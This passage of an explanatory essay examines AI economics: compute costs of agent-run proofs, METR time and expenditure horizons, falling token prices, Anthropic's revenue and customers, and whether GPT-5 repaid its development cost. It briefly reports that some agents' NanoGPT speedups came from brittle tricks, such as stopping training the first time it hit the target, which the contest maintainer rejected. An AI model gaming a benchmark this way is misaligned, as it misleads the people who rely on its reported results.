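The costs OpenAI has published for other proofs have a similar gap. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI reported ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, each for less than $2,000 at the public prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't report how many problems it had tried without success. If it had tried 50 problems in total at $2,000 each, the average cost per proof would have been $10,000. Willison adds that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens searching for weaknesses in cryptography.

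The Navier–Stokes proof used far more compute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of each problem, so that some tried to prove a statement and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to solve a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

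The Navier–Stokes proof used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the Euler result. The agents wrote an average of about 13 million tokens each. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. That check solved the problem of selecting a correct answer, which limits voting, so OpenAI needed only one of its many attempts to be right.

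The run can't show how much of the success came from the extra compute. OpenAI had begun training the internal model only on 28 August, and it switched the agents to an improved version partway through. Its staff also chose which problem to concentrate on and which ideas to share. OpenAI has not published results for smaller teams of agents on the same problem.

OpenAI's announcement gives no cost. Willison estimates that the tokens used on all the problems the agents tried cost $15 million. That works out to $7.5 million for each of the two they solved, Euler and Navier–Stokes, excluding the cost of training the model.

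## Whether customers will pay for heavier use

OpenAI could decide that a famous proof was worth millions of dollars in tokens, but a paying customer compares the price of an answer with what a person or a cheaper model would charge for it. Ord's argument that running costs will limit scaling assumes that most customers won't pay much more for better answers. Part of that assumption can now be checked by comparing the cost of AI agents with the cost of people, and by looking at what Anthropic's customers have spent.

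### The hourly cost of an AI agent

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate what agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a curve of a model's success rate against the logarithm of the time people need for each task, and the model's horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of two hours, so its hourly cost is the cost of running it on a two-hour task, divided by two.

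To find that figure, Ord used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows how long a task each model can do at each level of spending. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model because METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it keeps the model running until the results stop improving, and sometimes far longer.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so a constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1, where ten times the money buys ten times the task length. The cost of human work follows a line like this, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The models' curves climb steeply and then flatten. For each model, Ord found the cheapest constant-cost line that touches the curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, 1% more spending extends the task length by more than 1%,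 and beyond it by less. Ord also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending extends the task length by only 1%, and admits that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. But the models' hourly costs rose steeply on longer tasks. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour by the time its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its ability, on tasks of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task a human engineer would do for $180.

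Those are the costs of one attempt, and half of all attempts fail on tasks at a model's horizon. If the customer can recognise a failure and try again, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. For o3 this is $1,050. For Grok 4 at its sweet spot it is 80 cents per hour of work, still less than 1% of the engineer's wage.

The o3 figure is also the least reliable. METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from o1's, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. If o3 cost a third as much, its $350 would fall to about $117, just below the engineer's $120. Some curves also jump at the end because the models gave no answer until the last moment, which makes it hard to see where they level off.

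In the chart, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The chart covers only a few models, though, and Ord did not plot the costs against release dates or calculate a trend line. Greenblatt's objection, which Ord accepted, also applies here, because an agent that METR stops partway does worse than one planned around a small budget. The chart is therefore better evidence that a model's last gains are expensive than of how fast costs rise from year to year.

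### When a higher cost leaves customers no worse off

Greenblatt judged rising costs by comparing them with what a person would charge. As a formula, the comparison is

agent's cost as a share of human cost = a / (w × h)

where a is what the agent spends on the task, h is the number of hours a person would need and w is the person's hourly wage. If a and h both triple in a year, the share stays the same. Ord gives this case as the harmless one. The table starts with an agent that does a two-hour job for $80, a third of what the $120-an-hour engineer would charge, and triples the length of the job every year.

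| Year | Length of job | Person's cost | Agent's cost if it triples yearly | Agent's cost if it rises fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 hours | $240 | $80 (33%) | $80 (33%) |
| 1 | 6 hours | $720 | $240 (33%) | $400 (56%) |
| 2 | 18 hours | $2,160 | $720 (33%) | $2,000 (93%) |
| 3 | 54 hours | $6,480 | $2,160 (33%) | $10,000 (154%) |

In the fourth column, the agent's bill and the customer's saving both grow 27-fold, with the saving rising from $160 to $4,320. In the last column, the agent costs more than the person by the third year. The columns differ by less than a factor of two a year, which is too small a difference to settle with a chart of a few models whose prices are uncertain.

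The calculation also assumes that the customer would otherwise have paid a person. A software company that employs engineers already budgets $6,480 for a 54-hour job. A household that asks a chatbot for holiday ideas has never paid anyone for that, so a constant ratio to human wages gives it little reason to buy a more expensive answer.

### The budget at which a person becomes the better buy

METR (2026) has since proposed comparing agents and people by an expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much improvement as a person would with the same money. The agent is usually the better buy up to that budget, and the person is beyond it. The measure suits tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, while the time horizon is based only on success or failure.

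METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To price their work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken about 140 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind the accepted changes, and raised those estimates to match the contributors' accounts. It settled on 16 hours for each 1% of extra speed. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

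METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, over five days, to improve on the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, improvements that would have cost a person roughly $2,500 and $3,750 to find.

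The result depends heavily on the estimated price of human work. METR recalculated it with a lower and a higher price:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because it left out the research papers and conversations that contributors drew on, which would make the true horizons longer. But the horizons could also be overstated, because the contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as stopping training the first time it hit the target.

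At the expenditure horizon, an agent costs as much as a person would charge for the same result, so a sensible customer would spend less. Suppose an agent finds a 0.8% speedup for $500 and needs $3,250 to reach 1.3%. If a person would charge $2,000 for the first result and $3,250 for the second, the customer saves $1,500 by stopping at $500 and nothing by continuing. The customer also can't expect the same saving from repeating the $500 run. METR compares the agent to someone picking the apples within reach, who finds fewer on each return to the tree.

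METR's set-up was probably wasteful, since experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would change the horizons much, because the agents' results flattened out well before the money ran out. A price cut therefore does little to raise demand for work like this, but a better model can raise it a lot. Horizons rose from zero to several thousand dollars across models released within about a year of each other. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came later and might do better.

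The contest is also an unusually hard test, because contributors had already found many of the improvements, some of them with AI. METR measured agents working alone. People who use an agent for part of the work might achieve more than either would alone, although METR's earlier research found that AI help sometimes made people less productive.

### Why the best answers cost more while the same answers cost less

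Customers don't have to choose between today's price and a person. They can also wait. *The Price of Progress* estimates what waiting saves, by multiplying the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for them between April 2024 and November 2025. It then fits this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The equation uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer as the score and holds it constant, so β₂ shows how fast the price of a given score falls. Among models that no earlier model beat on both price and score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the range of plausible values includes no fall. On GPQA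 Diamond, prices fell fastest for the highest scores, at about 31-fold a year, and slowest for the lowest, at 1.7-fold.

Part of this fall came out of developers' profits. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Among open-weight models, the price of a given AIME score fell 4.7-fold a year, with better hardware accounting for a factor of about 1.4 and better algorithms for 3.3. Dividing the overall 11.7-fold fall by 4.7 gives about 2.5, which is the study's estimate of the effect of competition. On GPQA Diamond that factor was only about 1.2. Competition reduces the markup that is supposed to pay for the next model, whereas better hardware and algorithms reduce the cost of serving a token.

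Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold, but scoring one percentage point higher on the test takes 100 times as much computing. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, while matching the old score costs a tenth of what it did before.

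The share of progress that depends on higher spending varies by task. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the study held cost constant. On the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the best scores rose 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted ones. The comparison is rough because it uses five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it helped most in mathematics and coding and doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model.

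Customers who wait a few months can sometimes get similar performance for a tenth of the price. On the AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run through the test did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier. A developer that wants to charge for heavier use therefore has to find customers to whom a three-month delay matters, or keep releasing models that can do something new.

### What Anthropic's customers have spent

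Anthropic has found many customers who will pay for heavier use. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to September 2026, compared with about 950 customers a year earlier. Of the 11,900, more than 1,900 spent at least $1 million and about 250 spent at least $10 million.

The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This figure compares what customers from a year ago spent then with what they spend now, including those who have cut back or left. As The Indian Express explains, a group that spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900. Anthropic's revenue rose about thirteenfold over 12 months. If the two figures cover the same periods, roughly 70% of current revenue comes from customers it already had a year ago.

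A ninefold rise in spending is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether customers will pay more per answer. A company could spend nine times as much by asking nine times as many questions, by giving the tool to nine times as many employees, or by asking the same questions of a model that reasons for nine times as long. Only the last case tests Ord's claim directly. Wider use accounts for some of the growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of the customers above $100,000 now use both Anthropic's platform for programmers and at least one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. The distinction matters less for the developer's income, because nine times the tokens at the same markup bring in nine times the gross profit either way.

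The average may also hide a few very large increases. *Anthropic's S-1*, from OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance chiefs, reminds readers to look at medians. Anthropic's five largest customers made up about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. If all five halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about an eighth of its revenue. The prospectus warns that large customers may do this.

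According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's 11,900 large customers provided $26.1 billion of its revenue over the last 12 months, or 74%, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%, or roughly $230 a year each. That is 63 cents a day, not far from the dollar a day that Ord assumed households pay. Anthropic's growth is therefore good evidence about what businesses will pay, but very little evidence about whether households would pay $10 a day.

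Customers move to new models quickly, even though older capability keeps getting cheaper. OnlyCFO quotes Anthropic's statement that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. This doesn't show that customers would accept higher prices for new models, because some of the new versions came with price cuts.

### Slower growth and complaints about bills

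Those cuts, together with contractual discounts, reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter. With the same usage but no cuts or discounts, it would have grown about 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown. They may also have increased usage, in which case they explain even less.

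Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its other products is nearing saturation. thezvi instead thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to its rivals'. Users disliked several Claude Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and some people also claim that usage dips in the third quarter. Which explanation is right matters to the industry because customers who leave for a better OpenAI model still pay for heavy use, while customers who have run out of uses do not.

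October's figures fit the second explanation better than the first. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion during the month, to $81 billion. That is a 14% increase, and three such months would compound to 48%, about the same as the third quarter's growth. Growth stayed at its lower rate, at least for that month.

Companies had begun complaining about the size of their bills before the slowdown. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that business customers, who had been Anthropic's greatest strength, could become its weak point if they rebelled against the cost. They could switch to a rival. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody can make a three- or five-year bet on one AI supplier, because a competitor can jump ahead. OnlyCFO says that AI has quickly become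 the largest expense at every company, which must be an exaggeration, and doubts that most customers are seeing faster growth or lower costs in return.

Complaints of this kind are weak evidence about what customers will do, though better evidence about how they judge the spending. In the quarter after the Axios report, spending grew by the smallest percentage of the year, but customers still spent $5.4 billion more than in the quarter before. A company that tripled its AI budget to try the technology may keep that budget only if it can point to work that would otherwise have cost more.

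### From subscriptions to metered bills

Complaints like these are more likely when customers pay by the token, as Anthropic's business customers mostly do. Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to keep providing most of the company's revenue. As Friar noted, OpenAI has added usage-based prices alongside its subscriptions.

Agents make flat fees hard to sustain. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and tokens cost $10 per million to serve, the developer breaks even at 20 million tokens a month. A subscriber who runs coding agents all day and uses 100 million tokens costs $1,000 to serve, so the developer loses $800. If the developer instead charged $30 per million tokens, the same usage would bring in $3,000, or $2,000 after serving costs.

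The subscriber would probably use fewer than 100 million tokens at that price, though. Under the flat fee, another million tokens cost the subscriber nothing, so it made sense to use them for anything at all. Under metered pricing they cost $30, and some of the work isn't worth that. If usage fell to 30 million tokens, the developer would collect $900 and make a $600 profit. The subscriber would lose 70% of the computing but keep the part they valued most. The developer would make much less than the old usage suggested, but that is still far better than an $800 loss.

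Usage figures from subscribers are therefore weak evidence of willingness to pay. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence because its customers paid by the token for most of their usage, but this also makes the revenue easy to lose. The analyst Harrison Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* before the prospectus came out, said investors would need figures for retention and contract length to work out how much customers regularly pay. The retention figure was very high, but it measures the past year's spending and does not commit customers to any spending in the next.

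### The pull of cheaper models

Customers who pay by usage can also cut their bills by sending some of the work to cheaper models. *The Price of Progress* found that, as of November 2025, open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond across most of the low and middle price range, while closed models such as Anthropic's mostly held the top scores. A company with both easy and hard tasks doesn't need to pay top prices for all of them.

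Whether switching models saves money depends on how often each one succeeds and what a failure costs. METR's review of ways to measure agents describes a measure from Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. For each task, the customer picks the model or person with the lowest cost-of-pass. Suppose a leading model costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while an open-weight model costs 50 cents and succeeds 20% of the time. The leading model costs $6.25 per success and the open-weight model costs $2.50, so the customer should use the open-weight model and expect to run it about five times.

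That holds only if checking is free. If an employee spends $3 worth of time checking each attempt, the leading model costs ($5 + $3) ÷ 0.8, or $10 per success, and the open-weight model costs ($0.50 + $3) ÷ 0.2, or $17.50. The leading model is then cheaper, and the customer would pay up to $11 per attempt for it before switching. Retrying doesn't help on tasks that the open-weight model can't do at all. A customer who can trust every answer no longer has to pay for checking, and METR adds that going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

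Developers can charge most for extra computing where a person has to check the result and mistakes are expensive. But on current evidence, extra computing improves results most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often do the checking and a customer can most cheaply let an open-weight model try again.

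## Whether a model earns back its development cost

Revenue from heavy use also has to cover the model's development cost. The measure is again r, a model's gross profit after serving costs divided by its development cost, and the model has paid for itself once r reaches 1. Amodei's examples assumed an r of 2 or 3. For OpenAI's GPT-5, r can be 0.2 or 13, depending on which costs and sales the calculation includes.

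### Experiments and final runs

The final training run, which produces the version of a model that goes on sale, is a small part of the development cost. Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending went to final runs. OpenAI had told investors that its compute that year would cost $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research in 2024. With the $3 billion for training, that makes $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. Amortising over three years would make the total $6 billion.

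Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. For example, a run on 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $375 million. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $500 million in total, or a tenth of its spending on R&D compute.

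In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

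Dylan Patel estimated in 2026 that a leading developer devotes a sixth of its R&D compute to the models it releases. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on R&D in 2025, including $8.3 billion on AI compute, $4.6 billion on staff and $1 billion on data, which includes payments to human experts. If final training runs still took a tenth of the compute, they cost about $0.8 billion, or 6% of the total.

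Counting only final training runs can make development costs appear to fall when they are rising. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. At the time, OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was growing from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

### GPT-5's four months on sale

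*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study by Epoch AI with the newsletter Exponential View, estimates whether GPT-5 repaid its cost. The researchers had financial figures only for OpenAI as a whole, so they grouped everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, including the older GPT-4o, into a "GPT-5 bundle". The period runs from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to GPT-5.2's on 11 December.

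| Item | Estimate | How the study reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion | Monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December, averaging about $1.5 billion |
| Serving cost | $4 billion | OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, and the bundle brought in 47% of the year's revenue |
| Gross profit | $2 billion | Revenue minus serving cost, a margin of about 30% |
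| Staff | $1 billion | 40% of pay and stock awards, matching the share of compute used for inference |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | Spending in 2024, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |
| R&D before launch | $5 billion | 35% of the estimated $15 billion for 2025 |

Staff, marketing and administration costs used up nearly all the gross profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even on the bundle before paying for any R&D. The study's central estimate is a loss of 5% of revenue, with a range from a 30% loss to a 10% profit.

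For the development cost, Sevilla and colleagues counted everything OpenAI spent on R&D between releasing o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. They admit that the starting point is arbitrary. Earlier work on o1 helped GPT-5, and some of the spending between April and August will help later models. On their figures, OpenAI earned $2 billion in gross profit from a model that cost $5 billion to develop, a ratio r of 0.4. To recover $5 billion from $6 billion of revenue, it would have needed a gross margin above 80%.

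When first published in January, the study estimated a gross margin of about 50%. On 6 March, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of the serving cost and lowered their estimate of the marketing cost. The revised serving cost is based on a reported gross margin of 33% for OpenAI in 2025. Muppidi reported in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that this was down from 40% in 2024 and well short of OpenAI's forecast of 46%.

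News reports put OpenAI's sales and marketing spending at $300 million for all of 2024 and $2 billion for the first half of 2025. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the later figure probably included the computing used to serve free users, so they lowered their marketing estimate and now count that computing as a serving cost. This change lowers the gross margin without changing OpenAI's total costs. With a 50% margin, gross profit would have been $3 billion and r would have been 0.6, so GPT-5 did not pay for itself under either version.

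The technology writer Ed Zitron reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $19.18 billion of R&D, well above the study's $15 billion, and a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, below the study's $8.8 billion for inference. Assigning the same shares of these costs to the GPT-5 period raises R&D to $6.7 billion and gross profit to about $2.6 billion. The two changes nearly cancel, so r is still about 0.4.

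### The same model under other choices

The longer a model sells, the less development cost each month's sales have to cover. A $5 billion cost comes to $1.25 billion a month over four months, or about $420 million a month over a year. GPT-5's gross profit of roughly $500 million a month would have covered only the second amount. At that rate, the model needed ten months on sale to pay for itself. The table shows r for this and other choices.

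| Choice | Gross profit | Development cost | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own case | $2 billion | $5 billion | 0.4 |
| Subtract Microsoft's share of revenue | $0.8 billion | $5 billion | 0.2 |
| Leave out the cost of free users | $3.6–4 billion | $5 billion | 0.7–0.8 |
| A year on sale at the same monthly profit | $6 billion | $5 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with no further R&D | about $5 billion | $5 billion | 1.0 |
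| GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, with R&D on the updates | about $5 billion | over $9 billion | under 0.6 |
| The final run only | $2 billion | $0.15–0.37 billion | 5–13 |

OpenAI reportedly had to give Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, or $1.2 billion for this period. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and is not very informative about the economics of AI models. It still left OpenAI with less money for its next model.

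The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports a margin of about 70% for October 2025, but the margin for the year was 33%. The figures differ because the higher one counts only the servers used for paying customers, and free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference bill in 2025. The 70% margin is a good measure of what a subscription earns, but OpenAI also had to pay for the servers used by free users.

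Sales through cloud companies raise a similar difficulty because AI developers record them differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Anthropic records all the revenue when a cloud partner sells its models, then pays for the computing and gives the partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share and paid for no computing. Suppose a customer spends $100, the computing costs $40, and the cloud company keeps another $40. Anthropic would report a 20% margin on $100 and OpenAI a 100% margin on $20. Both would have $20 left to put towards development, and that amount matters more than the margin for repaying a model's cost.

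Whether to count a family of models together depends on how much its members share. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5 and its updates up to GPT-5.4 all built on earlier pre-training. Sevilla and colleagues are less sure, because GPT-5.2 has a later knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture. They estimate that GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 had together earned about $4 billion in gross profit by early March 2026. If earnings continued at February's rate for the seven weeks until GPT-5.5's release, the total would be about $5 billion.

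The GPT-5 family earned as much as the original model cost to develop, but the updates added to that cost. The study assumes at least two more months of R&D for GPT-5.2, at $1 billion a month or more, which raises the total to over $7 billion. The same assumption for GPT-5.4 raises it to over $9 billion. The family does better than GPT-5 alone, but it probably still fell well short of repaying its cost.

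The final run is the hardest to price, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that GPT-5's training run took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. On chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, at $2 an hour each, the run would cost about $150 million if the chips ran at 25% of peak speed and $370 million at 10%, which is closer to what reinforcement learning achieves. GPT-5 repaid that cost at least five times over. This comparison is a fair measure of whether OpenAI should have carried out the final run once the research was done, but it does not show whether sales could pay for the research.

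### What shortens a model's earning life

OpenAI replaced its models quickly. By Epoch AI's release dates, GPT-5 was the newest general model in its line for 98 days, GPT-5.1 for 28, GPT-5.2 for 84 and GPT-5.4 for 49. Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus every two to four months over roughly the same period. Most customers move to the company's next model, so earnings continue after each replacement, but the next model has its own development cost.

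Competition drives much of this pace. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within about three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 reportedly came from a "code red" effort at OpenAI to respond to its rivals. GPT-5.5 arrived one week after Anthropic's then-latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Releases this close together support Dwarkesh Patel's objection that a company can't skip the next model.

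Falling prices reduce what a model earns even if it stays on sale. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. That is a 50-fold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year.

If a model's price and serving cost both fall 3.7-fold a year while usage stays the same, its gross profit shrinks at that rate too. Let G be the gross profit it would earn in a year at its opening rate. Its total gross profit, however long it stays on sale, is at most

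G / ln(3.7) ≈ 0.77 × G

which is about nine months of opening profit. For GPT-5, G is about $6 billion, so the most it could ever earn is $4.6 billion, slightly less than its development cost. Usage would have to grow 3.7-fold a year just to keep profits level. OpenAI's usage has in fact grown very quickly, but much of that growth goes to newer models with development costs of their own.

Part of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. His analysis, covered in Japanese by HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, scores models on one fixed index of benchmarks so that old and new ones are comparable. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached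 that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap depends on the test and the date. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for 2026 on its own index, and its *Leading AI companies* reports a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills.

A developer whose lead lasts three months has little time to recover its costs. At GPT-5's rate, three months of gross profit is $1.5 billion, less than a third of what the model cost to develop. Followers may have lower costs to recover, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which may have reduced its costs further.

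Some customers keep using a model after a cheaper one catches up. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), closed developers took 96% of the model revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by tokens were open-weight, but the two figures come from different years, and tokens on cheap models bring in little money.

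The best open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 chips. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most capable closed model, while the cost of each task falls sharply once an open-weight model can do it. A closed model's earnings therefore decline task by task, so the three-month gap is better read as the start of that decline than as the end of the model's earnings.

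### More revenue per customer, less for development

Longer reasoning and teams of agents can make each customer more valuable to a developer while making it harder to repay development costs. The table compares two hypothetical subscribers.

| Subscriber | Pays per month | Cost to serve | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | $20 | $8 | $12 | 60% |
| Heavy user of agents | $200 | $170 | $30 | 15% |

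A heavy user who pays $200 a month contributes $30 to development after computing costs, while a light user who pays $20 contributes $12. To repay $5 billion, the developer would need about 167 million monthly payments from heavy users or 417 million from light users. Serving the heavy users would take $28 billion of computing, compared with $3.3 billion for the light users, so a developer short of chips would recover its costs far sooner from light users. If the heavy user's computing cost more than $188 a month, the developer would make less from that customer than from the light user.

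A fixed markup on every token keeps the margin steady as use rises, but flat fees, discounts for large customers and capacity bought in a hurry reduce it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and that it bought expensive capacity at short notice because demand for ChatGPT and its API exceeded expectations. Revenue grew only about 3.5-fold, so the margin fell.

Gross profit still rose, from about $1.5 billion to $4.3 billion. But at a 33% margin, OpenAI needs $15 billion of revenue to recover the cost of a $5 billion model, compared with $11 billion at the 46% margin it had forecast. When a model leads for only a few months, OpenAI may not have time to make the extra $4 billion of sales. It expects future margins of 52% to 67%, which would lower the required revenue to between $7.5 billion and $10 billion.

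Free users pay nothing for longer answers. OpenAI projected that advertising would earn about $2 per free user in 2026, or roughly $2 billion in total. Serving free users cost the company about $4 billion in 2025.

Older, cheaper models can help repay development costs. The research company FutureSearch predicted that developers' margins would stay above 50% through 2025. It found that they did on average across all models, but not on the newest ones. It attributes the higher average to business contracts and to customers shifting towards cheaper older models. If customers keep using an older model for simple work, it can keep earning money after its successor appears without further training costs, as GPT-4o did inside the GPT-5 bundle.

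## Who paid for research at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of GPT-5's return vary so much because outsiders cannot tell which of OpenAI's costs and sales belong to that model. Company accounts avoid most of that problem because they include every model, experiment and sale. They show how much of a developer's spending customers covered in a given period and how much investors covered.

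The claim that customers fund AI progress can mean three things. A customer can buy test-time compute for a task, such as running an agent overnight to find a bug. This improves the result on that task but doesn't improve the next model. A customer can also pay more for an answer than it cost to produce, and the developer can spend the difference on research. Finally, investors and lenders can decide, because customers are paying, to fund research that those payments don't cover.

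One sale can do all of these. If a company pays $100 for tokens that cost $15 to generate, $15 covers the computing it used and $85 goes towards the developer's other costs. The sale may also lead investors to put in more money.

### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic earned $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage fees, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), and the rest from subscriptions. The table shows where the money went. Tom's Hardware estimated the figures for free use and research, and the other costs are what remains after subtracting compute.

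| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| – serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
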